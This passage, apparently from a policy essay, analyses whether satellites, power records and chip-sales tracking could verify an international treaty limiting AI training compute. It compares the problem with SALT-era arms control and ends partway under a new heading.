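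The model's errors in estimating power have been moderate. Product specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be between half and twice the estimate, depending on how the operator sets up the equipment, but Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. Where it had another figure to compare with, such as one derived from a known number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch believes that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. If so, when it estimates 100 MW, there is an 80% chance that the true figure is between about 71 and 140 MW.

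These results probably overstate how accurate the model would be at an unfamiliar site, because the researchers had adjusted it to fit the same reference figures. The model also depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1,500 MW. They noticed the mistake because that was far too much for a building of its size, but a smaller mistake of the same kind could easily have gone unnoticed.

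The researchers compare several sources where they can. For Stargate Abilene they had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. Some of these estimates came from reports of the site's capacity rather than from images, and a government breaking an agreement would be very unlikely to publish such reports.

At its launch in November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By 3 December 2026, Epoch put the share at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30–79%. Epoch calculates this share by comparing the compute at the sites in the database with its estimate of all AI chips sold. The database now covers 99 sites, which Epoch says have a combined IT power of 15,700 MW.

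A small research group found this much using commercial images and public documents, but the owners of these sites were mostly not hiding them, and many had announced them. The other half of the world's AI compute is not necessarily hidden either. Epoch concentrates on the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and says that many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount.

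### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists study compared photographs of two sites with what companies had said about them. It shows what an analyst can do with cheap or free images, but it is not a fully independent check of Epoch's work because its author had helped annotate pictures for Epoch's database.

One of the sites was in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where a company called Khazna was building a data center with 20 halls of 5 MW each. On 15 October 2024 Khazna announced that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image taken the day before shows the outline of the site and a strip of disturbed earth, so the announcement was accurate.

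Khazna's statement on 21 April 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete was probably inaccurate. A picture taken on 3 April shows that the builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. According to the study, the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had first promised to have the site working by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it moved the completion of an initial phase to December 2026.

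Khazna had a commercial reason to exaggerate its progress, whereas a state exceeding a limit would want to understate its own. An analyst who knew where to look could detect either in photographs, even at a resolution of several metres, because the disagreement was about whether a large part of a building existed.

Measuring a site's power was harder. Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has about 200,000 chips. Epoch's method gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW based on the site's cooling equipment. The range included the published figure of 300 MW, but its top was two and a half times its bottom.

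The substations allowed a closer estimate. In July 2024 the local utility published a satellite picture marking an existing 8 MW substation and the site of a planned 150 MW one. A later picture shows a third substation about as big as the second, which suggests another 150 MW. The utility had said in May 2025 that it was building one to supply that amount. The comparison worked well because the utility had already published the capacity of the similar substation next door. Without that figure, the analyst would have known only that xAI was adding a lot of power.

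The gas turbines at Colossus were even easier to check from outside, since an observer only had to count them. xAI's permits covered 15 temporary turbines. In the spring of 2025, campaigners sent an aircraft over the site, and its photographs showed 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite picture from October shows 12.

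The October picture supports the study's view that a satellite could have made the original discovery. But an aircraft made it, and a foreign government could not have sent one without permission. Under a treaty like the 1972 agreements, the parties would have to rely on satellites.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Epoch's estimates for American sites benefit from permits, utility statements and an industry that discusses its projects openly. China publishes less such information, so a Chinese site better shows how the method would work between rivals. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye 2026), published on 12 November 2026, gives Epoch's estimate for a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips.

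The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the south and west zones, the roofs have many cooling towers and chillers. In an August 2026 image of the north zone, one building has three towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbour has no visible cooling equipment. Modern AI servers can use more than ten times as much power as typical servers in the same space. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the north zone probably did ordinary computing and left it out, although an estimate based on floor area would have included it.

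The cooling model gave a total of 286 MW for the four remaining buildings. Cottier and Bye also had to decide which of the four were running. In one picture, water vapour seems to be rising from a cooling tower. In another, some of the fans have coloured "ghosts" around them. Many satellite cameras record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan blade appears in a different place in each colour. From signs like these, they judged that three of the buildings were running.

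The dated pictures described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also suggest how much warning such a site provides. Crews began clearing the land in October 2023, and fans were turning on the first of the AI buildings by June 2025, 20 months later. In March 2026 a second building had its cooling towers, but no vapour rose from them and a crane still stood over the roof, so Epoch AI did not count the building as running until May. The third was running by August. Epoch AI expected the fourth to start in late December, three months after the local authorities had accepted it as complete. On average, the buildings took about two years from the start of the outer shell to full operation.

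Epoch could estimate little more than power and dates from the photographs. According to a published report, about 76% of racks across the district were in use, so Epoch reduced its figures, to 170 MW for the three working buildings. It then inferred the number and type of chips from its estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. This gave about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B. The total was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

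Nobody outside Huawei can say how accurate this is, because Huawei has published no figure to compare it with. Cottier and Bye did check that it was plausible. It would mean that by August the site had taken about 11% of all the 910C chips Huawei had made available, which seems reasonable for one of the largest AI data centers in China. Huawei also wasn't trying to hide the campus, since construction began after an official ceremony.

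The estimate is good enough to support Cottier and Bye's comparison. They found that Horinger had about 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, then the world's largest AI data center. Epoch's more recent figure for Colossus 2 would lower that share to between 5 and 6%. Even at the top of the estimate's confidence interval, Horinger would have only about a tenth as much compute as Colossus 2.

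### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024 two researchers on AI compute, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, argued that satellite pictures were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, their reason was that it is hard to tell from a picture how many chips a site has, what type they are and how much power the site consumes. Heim also co-wrote the 2025 report by Baker and others that left satellites out of its six layers.

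According to the study, satellites cannot see chips, but their images can still be used to confirm that a company has built what it said it would, to follow construction and to estimate capacity roughly.

Work since 2024 has answered part of the objection. At large sites with visible cooling equipment, Epoch can usually estimate power capacity to within a factor of 1.4, which is better than Heim and Pilz's argument might suggest. But these estimates don't show how much power a site is using. A photograph can show that a fan is turning but not how fast, and a half-empty hall may have as many cooling towers as a full one.

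The objection still holds for chips. Epoch had to work out the type and number of chips at Horinger with the help of sales estimates, which depend on knowing what a company makes and where it sends its products. That is close to the chip tracking that Scher and Thiergart recommended instead of searching for buildings.

Satellite pictures can support a claim that one site has more than ten times the compute of another, because no likely error is that large. Treaty verifiers, however, would need to know whether a site exceeded a specific limit. If the limit were 100,000 H100-equivalents, the estimate for Horinger would be too uncertain to show whether Huawei had exceeded it.

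## How small or well hidden a data center can be

Epoch AI already knew where Horinger was when it began counting fans. Treaty monitors would also have to find unannounced sites, and their chances of doing so would depend mainly on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites of four sizes, using a rough rate of 1 kW per chip: 100,000 H100-equivalents (about 100 MW), 10,000 (10 MW), 1,000 (1 MW) and 100 (100 kW).

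The search for undeclared chips will probably be the first part of enforcement to fail as sites get smaller. Once inspectors know where a chip is, they can monitor it in person or with instruments, however few other chips surround it, and new chips come from a handful of known factories. An undeclared site leaves only traces, such as cooling equipment, power use and sales records, which become harder to notice as the site shrinks.

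### Cooling equipment at four sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide. Horinger, with about 81,000, is nearly that big.

A site with 10,000 chips can fit in a building of about 2,000 m², roughly 45 m on each side. But it has to get rid of about 10 MW of heat, usually with a row of tall cooling towers on the ground or a large water-cooled chiller plant. Operators rarely find such equipment worth buying below 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000 m² building would look unusual. But if there were a million smaller buildings, 3% would still be 30,000. Analysts would have to distinguish the tall towers from the smaller packaged ones that some ordinary buildings have on their roofs.

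A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no cooling towers. Manufacturers' standard designs for 1 MW use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that also cool hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices. With 100 H100-equivalents, the whole site fits in a 12-metre container, and its outdoor cooling units are the size of ordinary air conditioners. About 43% of American commercial buildings have packaged air conditioning of this kind.

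A sharper camera would not help much, because the equipment on a small data center is the same as on other buildings. Aircraft and drones can take pictures with a resolution of centimetres, but the pictures would show the same equipment, and flying over another country requires permission. CIA interpreters could identify silos more easily, because almost nothing else looked like a group of ten lidded shafts several kilometres apart.

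Cooling can also be a misleading clue for data centers above 10 MW. Amazon's standard buildings lack obvious fans, so analysts have to recognise them by their generators, substations or general design. Part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio is in weatherproof tents. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI had to combine land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of cooling equipment to estimate the site's capacity. Both companies operate openly, but such documents might not exist for a secret site.

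### The classifier behind the 10 MW figure

Koopmanschap and Barten support their 10 MW limit with a single test of a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier, a program that sorts buildings into data centers and others, recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the four was a small university cluster.

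The paper does not report how many large sites the program recognised, and the result means little without that number. If there were ten, a program that normally finds only 75% of large sites would still have found them all about 6% of the time. If there were 50, finding them all would be good evidence that the program finds at least 94% of large sites. The four missed small sites are weak evidence too, because a program that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row about once in 16 tries.

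None of the four was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test cannot show where in that range detection begins to fail. The limit could be well below 10 MW.

The paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate either, though the rate would largely determine whether searching a whole country is practical. Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings, ten of which are undeclared data centers above 10 MW. A program that found all ten but also flagged 1% of the others would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Analysts could probably check that many using sharper images, but a 10% rate would give them about 10,000 to check.

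Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on one open study. They argue that the study shows detection is possible at 10 MW, but does not establish the smallest site that anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and other sources.

### Steady loads in power records

Electricity records offer another way to search. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center running AI chips uses a large and nearly constant amount. A monitor would have to get the records from the local utility, either with its cooperation or by espionage.

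Many other electricity customers have steady loads. A 2023 survey by Pilz and Heim estimated with 70% confidence that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. They warned that this was probably an undercount because it missed some company-owned and Chinese sites. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with an average capacity of about 75 MW. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also run day and night.

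If undeclared AI sites are rare enough, even an accurate test for them will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one undeclared 10 MW AI site is among 1,000 other electricity customers with steady loads of that size, and a test classifies each customer correctly 95% of the time. The test would wrongly flag about 50 ordinary customers, so any one flagged customer would have only about a 2% chance of being the AI site.

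The odds get much worse for smaller sites. The 2023 survey has no count at 1 MW, but it estimates that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW. With 10,000 other steady loads, the same test would produce 500 false alarms, and the chance that a flagged site is the hidden data center would fall to 0.2%. A 0.1 MW site would be one of millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States, including shops with large refrigerators. Testing a million of them would produce 50,000 false alarms.

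Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining power records with satellite pictures, since a building that looks ordinary may use an unusual amount of electricity. They treat the two kinds of evidence as independent, which is probably too optimistic. A hospital has a chiller plant and a steady load, so it could cause a false alarm in both searches. The combination would be most useful for buildings where the power records and pictures conflict, such as a small warehouse using 10 MW.

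### What proposed limits would require

To compare proposed limits on FLOP with what satellites can find, monitors have to convert them into megawatts. Suppose that an H100 can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that a training run achieves 40% of this, and that the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip then does

*10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP*.

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore needs about 320 chips. At 1 kW each, they draw about 0.3 MW.

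*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest published limit, a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten compare it with three other 2025 proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues) would ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) would both ban runs above 10²⁷ and require a licence above 10²⁵. Two existing laws use similar thresholds but do not ban any runs. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the European Union requires safety evaluations above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California requires transparency and incident reports from developers who train models above 10²⁶.

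| Training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Power | Limits at this level | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.3 MW | Ban (Scher and colleagues) | No |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 3 MW | Ban (Al Ramiah and colleagues); licence (Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre); EU law | Doubtful |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 32 MW | California law | Probably, if nobody hides it |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 320 MW | Ban (Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre) | Very probably |

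Satellites could thus help enforce a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, since a training run of that size would need a site about four times as powerful as Horinger, but they could do little to enforce one at 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would require about 21,000 chips and 21 MW on these assumptions.

The figures in the table could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Including cooling and other equipment, H100s need 1.6 to 1.9 kW each, although 1 kW is about right for newer chips that do the same work. The example also assumes 16-bit numbers, and a developer using the faster 8-bit format would need about half as many chips. Neither change would make a 10²⁴ run visible or a 10²⁷ run invisible. The 10²⁵ row is less certain, because a run drawing 5 or 6 MW would fall in the range where Clymer's test had no sites.

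Time matters more than either of these assumptions. A site with 10,000 H100s, the supposed detection limit, would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days and 10²⁶ in about 290. A developer willing to wait longer can break the same compute limit with a smaller site. The longer run also gives monitors more time to find the site, but this helps only if the site has something they can notice.

Some proposals also limit how fast a group of chips can calculate. Satellites are better suited to checking this kind of limit, because outdoor equipment is evidence of a site's capacity but not of how much it is used. Miotti and colleagues would ban anything faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre would ban anything faster than 10²⁰, or about 100,000. At roughly 1 kW per chip, those groups would use 10 and 100 MW. Both proposals would require a license at a hundredth of those speeds, or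 about 100 and 1,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, a number that uses about as much power as a few homes with electric heating.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Monitors can also start from chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates how many AI chips exist and who owns them, using chipmakers' accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate from this that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, can be traced to a named company. These totals are probably in H100-equivalents, not individual chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at about a quarter of the world total.

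A few companies buy most of the chips, which makes those chips easier to trace. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

Of the remaining 4.5 million, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners. Most of the other owners are probably not hiding anything. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses and scientific laboratories among them. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud companies, has 850 MW of working data centers, which at 1 to 1.7 kW per H100-equivalent would account for 500,000 to 850,000 of the 3.36 million.

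Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect further work to trace many of these chips too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since such a cluster could contain only unaccounted-for chips. A million H100-equivalents is as much as all of Stargate Abilene, and could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month. On its own, the sales check would not rule out a violation of any of the limits in the table.

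Sales records are more useful in combination with satellites. The records can be used to estimate the most chips that could be missing, and satellite images the most that could be together at one site. A single site with a million H100-equivalents would need roughly 1,000 MW, and monitors would be very unlikely to miss its construction. Housing the same chips at 10 MW sites would take about 100 buildings.

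Epoch AI estimates which companies own chips but does not try to establish where the chips are, even by country. It usually counts a chip as sold when the maker delivers it, often to a firm that assembles servers, and weeks or months may pass before anyone switches it on. If the owner resells the chip, the estimate may never reflect the resale.

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can go missing in practice. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 was about a third of all the AI compute in China, and more than twice what a 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need. Epoch's ownership estimate of 1.12 million for China excludes these smuggled chips.

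Indictments and press investigations document close to 300,000 of the smuggled H100-equivalents, so most of the chips in the median estimate are undocumented. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation that investigates illicit trade, also found that its count of diverted chips, based on six months of government records, almost certainly understated the true volume.

A treaty could improve on this record. Resale is hard to stop under export controls because sellers can ship chips to most of the world but not to a few countries. Under an agreement that covered all the main producers, monitors could follow every new chip from the factory to its destination, and would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is feasible because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the high-speed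 memory they need, and one makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Scher and Thiergart suggest starting with declarations and physical counts, then using cameras to ensure that the chips stay where they are. Unlike satellite monitoring, these measures require access to facilities.

### Deliberate concealment

The 10 MW limit applies to owners who are not trying to hide their data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government were hiding one, monitors could not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they call this part of their analysis very uncertain. Clymer's test does not reduce that uncertainty, because a program's success with known data centers is little evidence of how it would do with disguised ones.

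To find a hidden data center, a monitor would rely less on spotting the finished building and more on detecting the work of setting it up. Somebody has to build or convert the site, supply it with power and equipment, bring in chips and hire people to run it. Baker and colleagues point out that data centers need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records could help to reveal one. Staff could also report it, though a small site has fewer potential whistleblowers. Instruments that pick up vibration, noise or electrical emissions might confirm what a suspicious building contains, even underground, but they work only from close by and so could not be used to search a whole country.

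In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge that hidden data centers on the seabed are comparatively unlikely but not impossible.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much AI compute a government could hide. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI development together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group thinks the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. In a passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, the group is 80% confident that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started diverting chips a year before the deal and did it competently.

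Even these small percentages represent a lot of computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million H100-equivalents, and 0.1% of that is about 20,000, roughly what the example above requires for a model like GPT-5. A share of 1.4% is about 280,000, nearly enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. The estimate comes from a model, not from any observed case, and the group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

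### Training spread over many sites

All the figures in the table assume that a training run's chips are in one place. Developers normally prefer this because the chips exchange huge amounts of data during training. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less data, so the groups can cooperate over ordinary internet connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites start-ups that had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents. Covenant-72B, a newer model trained this way, has 72 billion. The paper warns that if the methods keep improving, monitors could lose the ability to detect the largest training runs by physical signs within a decade, though it is unclear whether the methods can keep up with the leading models.

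Dividing a training run among several sites weakens the link between the size of the run and the size of any one building. A monitor who can find every site above 10 MW could still miss a run divided among smaller ones. Rahman concludes from simulations that dispersed training could already exceed the lower proposed limits, but that its cost rises steeply with scale. High limits such as 10²⁷ FLOP are therefore much better protected than low ones. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that if several sites of around 5,000 chips can act as one, monitors may have to watch even fairly small data centers.

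The draft treaty by Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) required registration of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), MIRI explains that a network of smaller groups would already have been illegal, but that monitors who found one group would have had trouble proving it belonged to a network. MIRI therefore added a second limit, so that any group with more than 1,280 GB of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would also have to register. MIRI expects the change to nearly double the cost of a secret network and make it need about five times as many sites.

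More sites give monitors more chances to find one. If each site had a 1% chance of exposure in a year, independently of the others, a network of ten would have about a 10% chance of at least one being exposed, and a network of 100 about 63%. MIRI argues that a network large enough to train a leading model would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians to visit them, and that somebody would almost certainly report it. This argument is reasonable for the largest runs but weaker for a run just above 10²⁴ FLOP, which needs only a few hundred chips. The discoveries MIRI has in mind would come from whistleblowers, chip records and inspectors rather than satellites.

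### Falling compute needs

Better chips and training methods will gradually make each of these searches harder. As performance per watt improves, a training run that now needs a site big enough for satellites to find may later fit into one they would miss, even if the treaty's limit stays the same.

Better training methods create a separate problem because they reduce the computation needed to produce a model of a given ability. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would then allow increasingly capable models, and governments would have to lower it to keep restricting the same abilities. Koopmanschap and Barten note that how long current enforcement methods remain useful depends on the speed of both trends.

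Suppose that the computation needed for some dangerous ability halves every year while performance per watt rises 1.5 times, close to the recent rate. The power needed would then fall to a third of its previous level each year. A model that takes 320 MW today would take about 12 MW after three years and 4 MW after four. Between seven and eight years from now, it would take 100 kW, the power draw of a container-sized data center.

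The halving is an assumption, and an agreement might slow it by restricting research. Plan A relies partly on such restrictions and has a timeline of a few decades. But the process still has an end, according to Astral Codex Ten's account of the plan. Once a university's equipment is enough to train a dangerous model, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and two governments that distrust each other could no longer rely on an agreement.

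## Would a SALT-style bargain work for AI compute?

SALT I did not need inspectors because satellites could count silos and find an illegal one before it was finished, and because both governments wanted limits enough not to interfere with each other's satellites. Each side also accepted that the photographs used to check the agreement would show the other where to aim its missiles. A similar bargain over AI compute would have to meet the same conditions.

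Writers on AI often turn to nuclear history for guidance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that do so. But *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers) argues that AI, as a general-purpose technology, is too different from nuclear technology for the analogy to guide policy. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), by two nuclear policy specialists, argues that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

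In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) find nuclear history useful on verification, but warn that people writing about AI tend to confuse two kinds. One is the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks that a country isn't diverting material from civilian reactors to weapons. The other is arms control verification, in which states check each other against limits they have negotiated. It can be very intrusive, as under the INF Treaty, or entirely remote, as with the worldwide sensor network that detects nuclear tests. The question here is how much of an AI agreement could be verified remotely.

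### Rules that satellites could check

A missile silo had one purpose, but the chips in a data center can train a model in the morning and answer users' questions in the afternoon, and the building would look the same from above. Satellites likewise could not count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. NIPP, an American defence policy institute, calls it a category error to apply "count-and-cap" verification to AI, because states are really competing over industrial inputs. Some of those inputs can be counted, though, so the strength of the objection depends on which rule the parties choose.

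A cap on the power of any one site comes closest to the 1972 limits. Suppose that a treaty allowed no site above 100 MW of IT power, and that monitors could estimate power as well as Epoch AI does, to within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases. To be about 90% sure of a violation, they would need an estimate of 140 MW or more. They usually couldn't make a firm accusation against a site of 120 MW, but the parties could accept this if they allowed for that margin when setting the limit. A more difficult problem is that equal caps on power would favour the United States, because a megawatt at Stargate Abilene supports about 2.6 times as much AI compute as one at Horinger.

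A freeze on construction would be easier to check, as it was for silos, by comparing new photographs with a thorough set from the starting date. But companies could still replace old chips with better ones in existing buildings, much as the United States put three warheads on missiles in existing silos under the 1972 freeze. If compute per megawatt continued to grow by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 a year, a frozen site could have five to ten times as much compute after five years, the term of the Interim Agreement.

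Both rules would also need a definition of an AI data center, since most data centers do ordinary computing. SALT II's negotiators counted all look-alike silos as holding MIRVed missiles. An AI treaty could similarly count any building with more than a certain amount of cooling for its floor area, whatever computers it held. Some cloud companies' ordinary data centers would then count against the limit, and the companies might prefer to let inspectors in to prove that those buildings do ordinary computing. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues tries to make AI data centers easier to distinguish by asking states to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers. It takes the idea from START, which kept ICBMs away from space-launch sites.

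Limits on training are much harder to check from outside. Satellites can put an upper bound on how much calculation a site has done, because it can't do more than its capacity allows. On the 16-bit assumptions used earlier, a site with 10,000 H100s could do about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so it could not have broken a limit of 10²⁷ by itself. Abilene could do about 3 × 10²⁷ in the same time, so satellites could not rule out a violation there. Its owner also has good commercial reasons to run it at full power every day, so full power use would not show that a violation had occurred.

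Scher and colleagues suggest a physical way to separate training models from running them. With 2025 methods, training needed far more communication between chips than running a finished model did, so slower network cables could leave chips able to serve users but not to train large models. The idea resembles SALT II's rule for telling tankers from bombers, but the cables are indoors, so someone would have to inspect them on site.

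A complete shutdown would be easier to see. The draft treaty requires owners to switch chips off whenever monitors can't tell what they are being used for. If a whole site shut down, its fans would stop, its cooling towers would give off no vapour and its roof would cool. Satellites could help confirm the shutdown, but the owner might move the chips elsewhere. The draft relies on inspectors to check that the chips stay off.

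Satellites could not help verify a limit on what AI can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer such a limit, but chose one on computation because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. If a treaty did limit ability, based on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, a monitor would have to run the model or trust someone who had. A company could also train two models of very different ability at the same site with the same amount of electricity.

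### Time to build and time to train

A big data center usually takes 18 to 30 months to go from planning to service, so a cap or a freeze would give about as much warning as the limits on silos did. A limit on training would give much less, because a company may have already built the data center legally before it breaks the rule.

The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly groups of chips could reach that figure. They assume 8-bit numbers and half of the chips' peak speed, which makes training about two and a half times faster than in the earlier examples. The last column of the table shows the times for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same rate.

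| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |

Diplomacy would struggle to keep up with these times, even on the draft's unusually fast schedule. A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the treaty's Executive Council could order an inspection, and the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours. Even if the Council decided instantly, the process could take six days, long enough for a group of about 2,000 H100-equivalents to pass 10²⁴ FLOP.

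The Council might fail to reach a decision, because it would initially consist of the United States and China and could order an inspection only by consensus. Each country could therefore block an inspection of itself. Soviet delegates wanted much the same right in the 1958 test ban talks. The draft partly avoids the problem by placing declared chips under continuous monitoring from the start, so the slow procedure would matter mainly for undeclared sites.

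A violation discovered late would also be harder to undo than it was with missiles. The Soviet Union could demolish the Krasnoyarsk radar six years after the Americans had photographed it, but the owner of a trained model can copy its files. In his article on verifying AI limits, Daley writes that a system which detects a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He therefore wants evidence from the chips during training.

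Leaving the treaty raises the same difficulty. Under the 1972 agreements, either side could withdraw on six months' notice, less time than it took to build a new missile force. Under the draft, the notice period would be 12 months, but that would help little if the departing state kept 100,000 chips and could break the limit the day it left. It would therefore have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment before leaving. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties.

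Limits on capacity could restore some of the lost time. A country whose largest group of chips had 10,000 H100-equivalents would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at the rate in the table. Satellites could help enforce such a limit, at least against training at a single site. But Abilene alone has about a hundred times that capacity, so governments would have to break up sites that companies have spent years building. SALT I required nothing comparable, because it mostly let each side keep what it had.

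### Who would want the bargain

Daley thinks the two governments might accept an arrangement to warn each other, which would be weaker than a cap. In his example, the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above an agreed size and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop developing AI. Companies and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips, and a jointly run technical body would compare a narrow selection of those records with lists of chips and other evidence. If something did not match, the body could ask to visit.

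He argues that such a deal would suit both sides if each expects the other to keep developing AI and neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. Both must also stand to lose more from the emergency effort that a surprise would force on them than they could gain by hiding. But if a large enough lead would be decisive, the side that expects to have it would lose by giving warning and so would have no reason to join, though the side that expects to be behind might welcome the deal.

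Daley does not try to establish which of these is true. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America had paused in late 2025, the nearest Chinese company would have caught up in only about six months, which gives the hopeful case some support. A lead that short doesn't look like a monopoly, but it might become one if AI greatly speeds up AI research. A government that expects this could look at the same evidence and reasonably refuse a bargain.

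The United States and China are also much less equal than the superpowers were in 1972. The Soviet Union had more missiles and the United States had more warheads, so each had an advantage to protect and worried about the other's. At the end of 2025 China had roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, counting smuggled chips. A freeze would keep it at that share, and an equal cap would constrain American companies first. NIPP expects a general slowdown to benefit China because it is trying to catch up. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead, but think this is worth it because they regard superintelligence as a threat to everyone.

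A smaller bargain might avoid some of this. The two governments could notify each other of new sites above, say, 100 MW, and promise not to obstruct satellites or hide what is at the sites. That would not limit anybody's AI, and each side could check the notices against its own satellite images. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it would be a "closed" deal, with no inspectors.

China would probably give up more secrecy than the United States, whose companies already announce their sites and file public permits for generators and turbines. The Soviet Union objected to inspection in 1946 for the same reason. The gain in information might persuade an American government to accept a bargain when it would otherwise prefer to keep its lead, but China would want something in return. Chinese leaders might value firmer evidence that American companies were not hiding a much larger site, though they can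 already get much of that evidence from the news.

### Monitoring and targeting

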